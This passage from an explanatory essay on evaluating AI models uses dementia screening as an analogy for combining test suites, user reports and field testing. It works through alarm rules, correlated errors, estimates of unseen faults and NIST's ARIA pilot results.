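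Mackinnon and Mulligan also tried two simpler rules. Under the "or" rule, they counted a patient as a case if either measure was abnormal, for example an MMSE score below 24 or an IQCODE average above 4.0. With those thresholds, they detected significantly more of the patients with dementia than with the MMSE alone, without a significant drop in specificity. The "or" rule did about as well overall as the weighted sum, but the two can classify individual patients differently. A patient with 29 on the MMSE and 4.1 on the IQCODE is a case under the "or" rule but has a 17% chance of dementia according to the equation. The "and" rule, which requires both measures to be abnormal, brought no significant improvement. They could usually do as well by changing the MMSE threshold.

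The combination helped because the two measures err for different reasons. The MMSE can misclassify people with little education, while an informant's ratings can depend on mood and on the relationship with the patient. *Screening for dementia using an informant interview*, a separate study from the same year, found that education affected informants' ratings less than it affected MMSE scores. In Geneva the two measures correlated at −0.58 (a low MMSE score and a high IQCODE score both indicate problems), but much of that correlation arose because dementia affects both scores. The published averages imply a correlation of only about −0.28 among patients with the same diagnosis, so a mistake on one measure was only a weak sign of a mistake on the other.

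The size of the gain is less certain. Mackinnon and Mulligan measured it on the same patients they had used to fit the equation, which tends to exaggerate the gain. More than half of these patients had dementia, a far higher proportion than in the general population, and the researchers excluded anyone without an informant. Mackinnon, Khalilian and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 646 people aged 70 to 93 living in the community, and reported in *Improving screening accuracy for dementia in a community sample* (2003) that the combination again gave more accurate predictions. General practitioners can also use *The GPCOG*, which contains both test items and questions for an informant.

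AI developers would struggle to fit an equation like the one from Geneva, because they would need dozens of models or updates and an independent judgement of each one's everyday behaviour to use as the diagnosis. Simple rules about alarms are more realistic for now.

### Acting on either alarm or on both

In a hypothetical example, a company prepares 100 updates, 10 of which have a serious fault in everyday use. Its evaluation suite flags 60% of the faulty updates (a sensitivity of 0.60) and passes 90% of the good ones (a specificity of 0.90). Reports from a trial group of users have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. The example assumes that the two sources make errors independently.

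If the company acts on either alarm, it misses only the faults that both sources miss:

faults caught = 1 − (0.40 × 0.30) = 0.88

false alarms = 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.28

If it acts only when both raise an alarm, the shares are 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

| Rule | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite alone | 6.0 | 9.0 | 40% |
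| Reports alone | 7.0 | 18.0 | 28% |
| Either | 8.8 | 25.2 | 26% |
| Both | 4.2 | 1.8 | 70% |

The better rule depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it cancels the update, it should probably wait for both alarms, because acting on either would mean cancelling more than a quarter of its good updates. If it only spends two days investigating, it should act on either.

The company can also follow the parallel step with a sequential one. Suppose it sends the 34 updates with at least one alarm to a targeted check, which confirms 90% of the real faults and clears 95% of the good updates. It would then catch 7.9 faults with 1.3 false alarms, better than the "both" rule on each measure, but it would have to investigate all 34 updates.

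Acting on either alarm is especially useful when a test rarely raises false alarms but misses many real problems. *Development of a simple screening tool for determining cognitive status* describes short cognitive tests for early Alzheimer's disease this way, and many AI safety tests may be similar if they cover only a few of the ways a model can fail.

### Errors that the sources share

All of this assumed independent errors. If the suite and the users tend to miss the same faults, combining them helps less. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of faults that each source misses, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

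m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

With miss rates of 0.40 and 0.30, the probability that both methods miss a case is 0.12 when r is 0 and about 0.23 when r is 0.5. The same formula works for false alarms.

| Correlation between errors | Either: faults caught | Either: false alarms | Both: faults caught | Both: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
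| Highest possible | 7.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

When errors are independent, acting on either alarm catches 1.8 more faults than acting on the reports alone. This gain falls to 0.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and to zero at the highest possible correlation. The "both" rule also loses its main advantage, its low number of false alarms, which quadruples at a correlation of 0.5.

AI companies can easily create shared errors without noticing, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up data both to train and to test GPT-4o. A company could also create them by building its test suite entirely from past complaints, or by using the same language model to grade the tests and sort the reports.

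Tests and reports can also catch more faults together than they would if their misses were independent. In the example, the reports miss three faults. If the six faults the suite catches included those three, acting on an alarm from either source would find all ten, without either source becoming more accurate. A company that already collects good reports should therefore write new tests for what users seldom notice, such as factual errors and harm to other people.

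### Estimating what both sources missed

The overlap between two sources also gives some idea of how much remains undiscovered. The calculation is the same one that biologists use to count animals, applied here to kinds of fault instead of individual incidents. Suppose a company finds 40 types of fault in its logs and 30 types in users' reports, with 12 in common. The logs contained 12 of the 30 reported types, or 40%. If the log search finds 40% of all types, its 40 discoveries imply a total of

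(40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The company has seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, so about 42 remain unseen. With only 12 matches, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from roughly 75 to 145.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions, and the direction of the error depends on which one fails:

- **The sources find faults independently.** If a fault that turns up in one source is more likely to turn up in the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If the logs reveal mostly what is visible in the text, while users report mostly what happened afterwards, the estimate is too high.
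- **Every type is equally easy to find.** Both sources usually find conspicuous faults more easily, which makes the estimate too low. Faults that neither source could ever find don't enter the calculation at all.
- **The set of faults stays the same.** If the company updates the model between the log search and the reports, some faults will exist during only one of them. The overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.
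- **The company matches faults correctly.** If it fails to recognise that two descriptions concern the same fault, the estimate is too high. If it merges different faults, the estimate is too low.

If some faults are easier to find than others, the estimate can be far off. Suppose there are 140 types of fault, 40 conspicuous and 100 obscure. Of the conspicuous types, 20 appear in the logs and 20 in the reports, with 10 in both. Of the obscure types, 20 appear in the logs and 10 in the reports, with two in both. The company sees the same totals as before (40, 30 and 12) and still estimates 100 types, but 82 remain unseen instead of 42. It could correct this by making a separate estimate for each group, although an estimate based on two matches would be very rough.

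Conspicuous faults are probably common in practice, so a company should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate still helps the company decide whether to keep looking. If the two lists had shared 28 types, the estimated total would be about 43, and the company would have found nearly all the faults that these methods can find.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is one of the few public programmes that combine these methods. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three levels of testing. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application's developer claims it can do. In red teaming, people try to make its safeguards fail. Field testing examines the effects of regular use. According to the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), the programme traces the same tasks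 across all three levels.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were planning a trip, planning a meal, and learning about a television series without spoilers. Spoilers were a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information.

According to materials published by NIST (2025), model testing of the meal planner consisted of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy or a $50 budget. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences and chatted until they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire, which included a question about whether the application had given them information that conflicted with their requirements. Annotators also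 read and rated conversations from all three levels of testing.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results for three of the applications, using ratings from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and the annotators. The ratings form a *measurement tree*, with individual answers at the bottom. Each level above summarises the one below, first by question, then by type of judge, then by level of testing. The overall score is the highest score from the three levels of testing. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application isn't valid and reliable.

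| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B (television) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C (meals) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score is a version of acting on either alarm. Each of the three levels of testing produced the highest score for a different application, so a tester using only one level would have reported a lower risk for the other two applications. But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high, as does the top score on a leaderboard with many entries, and the pilot reported no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues therefore don't rank the models.

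A more basic limitation is that NIST had no record of how the applications behaved with real customers, so the ARIA pilot can't show whether the combined score predicts everyday behaviour better than model testing alone. Mackinnon and Mulligan could measure the benefit of combining because they had a psychiatrist's diagnosis of every patient to check their scores against.

The field testing also only approximated everyday use. NIST's pilot plan describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", and the participants did assigned tasks, like the volunteers in the Oxford medical trial. In an overview, NIST says it hopes that large numbers of such interactions will reveal how often an application affects people and which people it affects. Nineteen testers are too few for that, because even if all of them had used the same application, there would be a 38% chance of missing a problem that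 affects one user in 20.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* is about an ARIA red-teaming exercise whose findings NIST never released. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

Other researchers have proposed similar combinations. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas also pair field testing with red teaming. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) suggest using model judges before release, expert panels during deployment and psychological questionnaires for users afterwards. Their paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it can't show whether the stages would work together. They accept that evidence about what happens to users remains essential for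 validating the earlier stages.

### What disagreement can reveal

The meal planner in ARIA did badly in model testing but well with field testers, who rated it 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may handle automated single messages badly, or that the scripted prompts may not have resembled real meal planning.

NIST's annotators answered the same five questions about conversations from model testing and field testing. Their ratings, where lower is better, averaged 6.3 for the scripted conversations in model testing and 2.8 for the field testers' conversations. Like the field testers, the annotators thought that the application did much better with people, so field testers' failure to notice problems can't explain most of the gap between the two kinds of test.

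The other two explanations are harder to separate. Some scripted prompts begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which would make little sense if the application received each message on its own. NIST could send the field testers' messages by script and have people type the scripted ones in an ordinary conversation. The automated format would explain the gap if the score depended on how the messages were sent, and the prompts would explain it if the score depended on which messages were used. The samples were small, so the gap might also shrink if NIST repeated the test.

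The television application had the opposite pattern. Field testers gave it the worst score of the three levels, with median ratings at the midpoint for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Yet the median tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. An application that avoided spoilers by saying very little would produce these ratings. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a failure of the safeguards, but the testers' question covered only spoilers. Or testers who hadn't seen the series may not have recognised spoilers. Someone who knows the series could settle this by reading the transcripts.

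An average of the two sources would have hidden both puzzles.

The direction of a disagreement may also help to explain a case, even when it does not improve a forecast. *Examining the role of participant and study partner report* describes how concerns about an older person's memory change as dementia develops. At an early stage, people often report more problems than their informants do. The two accounts then become more similar, and they diverge again as the patient loses awareness of the illness. In this study, older people whose informants reported many problems had a higher risk of dementia, whatever they said about themselves. Even so, these reports did not improve the researchers' predictions of who would develop dementia.

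In the example of the 100 updates, where the suite and the users make independent errors, a disagreement between them is also a reason for concern. An update has a 20% chance of being faulty if only the suite raises an alarm and 15% if only the users do, compared with 10% for the average update and 2% if neither does. If a company let a good result from one source cancel an alarm from the other, it would release 4.6 of its 10 faulty updates for that reason alone.

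### Cost, privacy, gaming and comparability

The most obvious objection to mixed designs is their cost. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people and red teaming need specialised labour and substantial upfront investment. In the ARIA pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations. They still couldn't tell whether a safeguard had failed in 111 judgements from one set of 741. Developers can reduce the cost by running the cheap suite on every version and having people review only the versions that trigger an alarm. They can also try a new source for a few months and drop it if it only repeats what the suite finds.

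Privacy is harder to protect when researchers combine sources, because linking a complaint to a log means identifying the user's conversation. Overlap estimation avoids this because it needs only two lists of fault types, which a company could compare without releasing any conversations. Researchers can also recruit testers, who know that others will read what they write. But a man who is ashamed of his rash is unlikely to ask about it in a test, so using recruited testers protects privacy partly by leaving out some of the conversations that matter most.

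Developers may also learn to game the combined score. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that measurement trees could reduce gaming, partly because they show how the score is produced, but this could also help developers see which questions to train for. Using the highest score protects better against gaming. If a developer trained application A on the scripted prompts until its model-testing score fell to zero, the overall score would still be 2.88. The same training would lower application C's overall score only to 3.39.

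Whether a company requires one alarm or both before acting affects who can cheat. If either alarm is enough, a rival or an angry group of users can hold up an update by sending false reports. If both are required, a developer can prevent action by hiding a fault from only one source. A sequence is useful here too, because false reports are less effective when the company requires transcripts and reproduces the reported fault before making a final decision.

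The remaining objection is that mixed designs make products harder to compare. Each organisation tends to choose scenarios to suit its own product, and NIST warns that scores for applications with different tasks can't be compared. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft guide to testing, goes further by having organisations assemble customised assessments from a choice of events and tools. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST says the agency recognises the importance of both general and context-specific evaluation. A sensible compromise is to give every product the same core tests and add a part tailored to each use. Companies can also keep publishing benchmark scores, since adding other evidence doesn't make those scores less comparable.

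When two evaluations do share a structure and the same rules for summarising, Greenberg and colleagues propose a strict way to compare them:

X ≤ Y only if X's score is no higher than Y's at every point in the tree

Under this rule, a new version of the meal planner counts as no riskier than the old one only if it is at least as good on every question at every level of testing. If it recommended fewer forbidden ingredients but gave less complete recipes, the rule would not rank the two versions. That is inconvenient for a leaderboard, but someone with a nut allergy could reasonably choose the new version, and someone with no allergies the old one.
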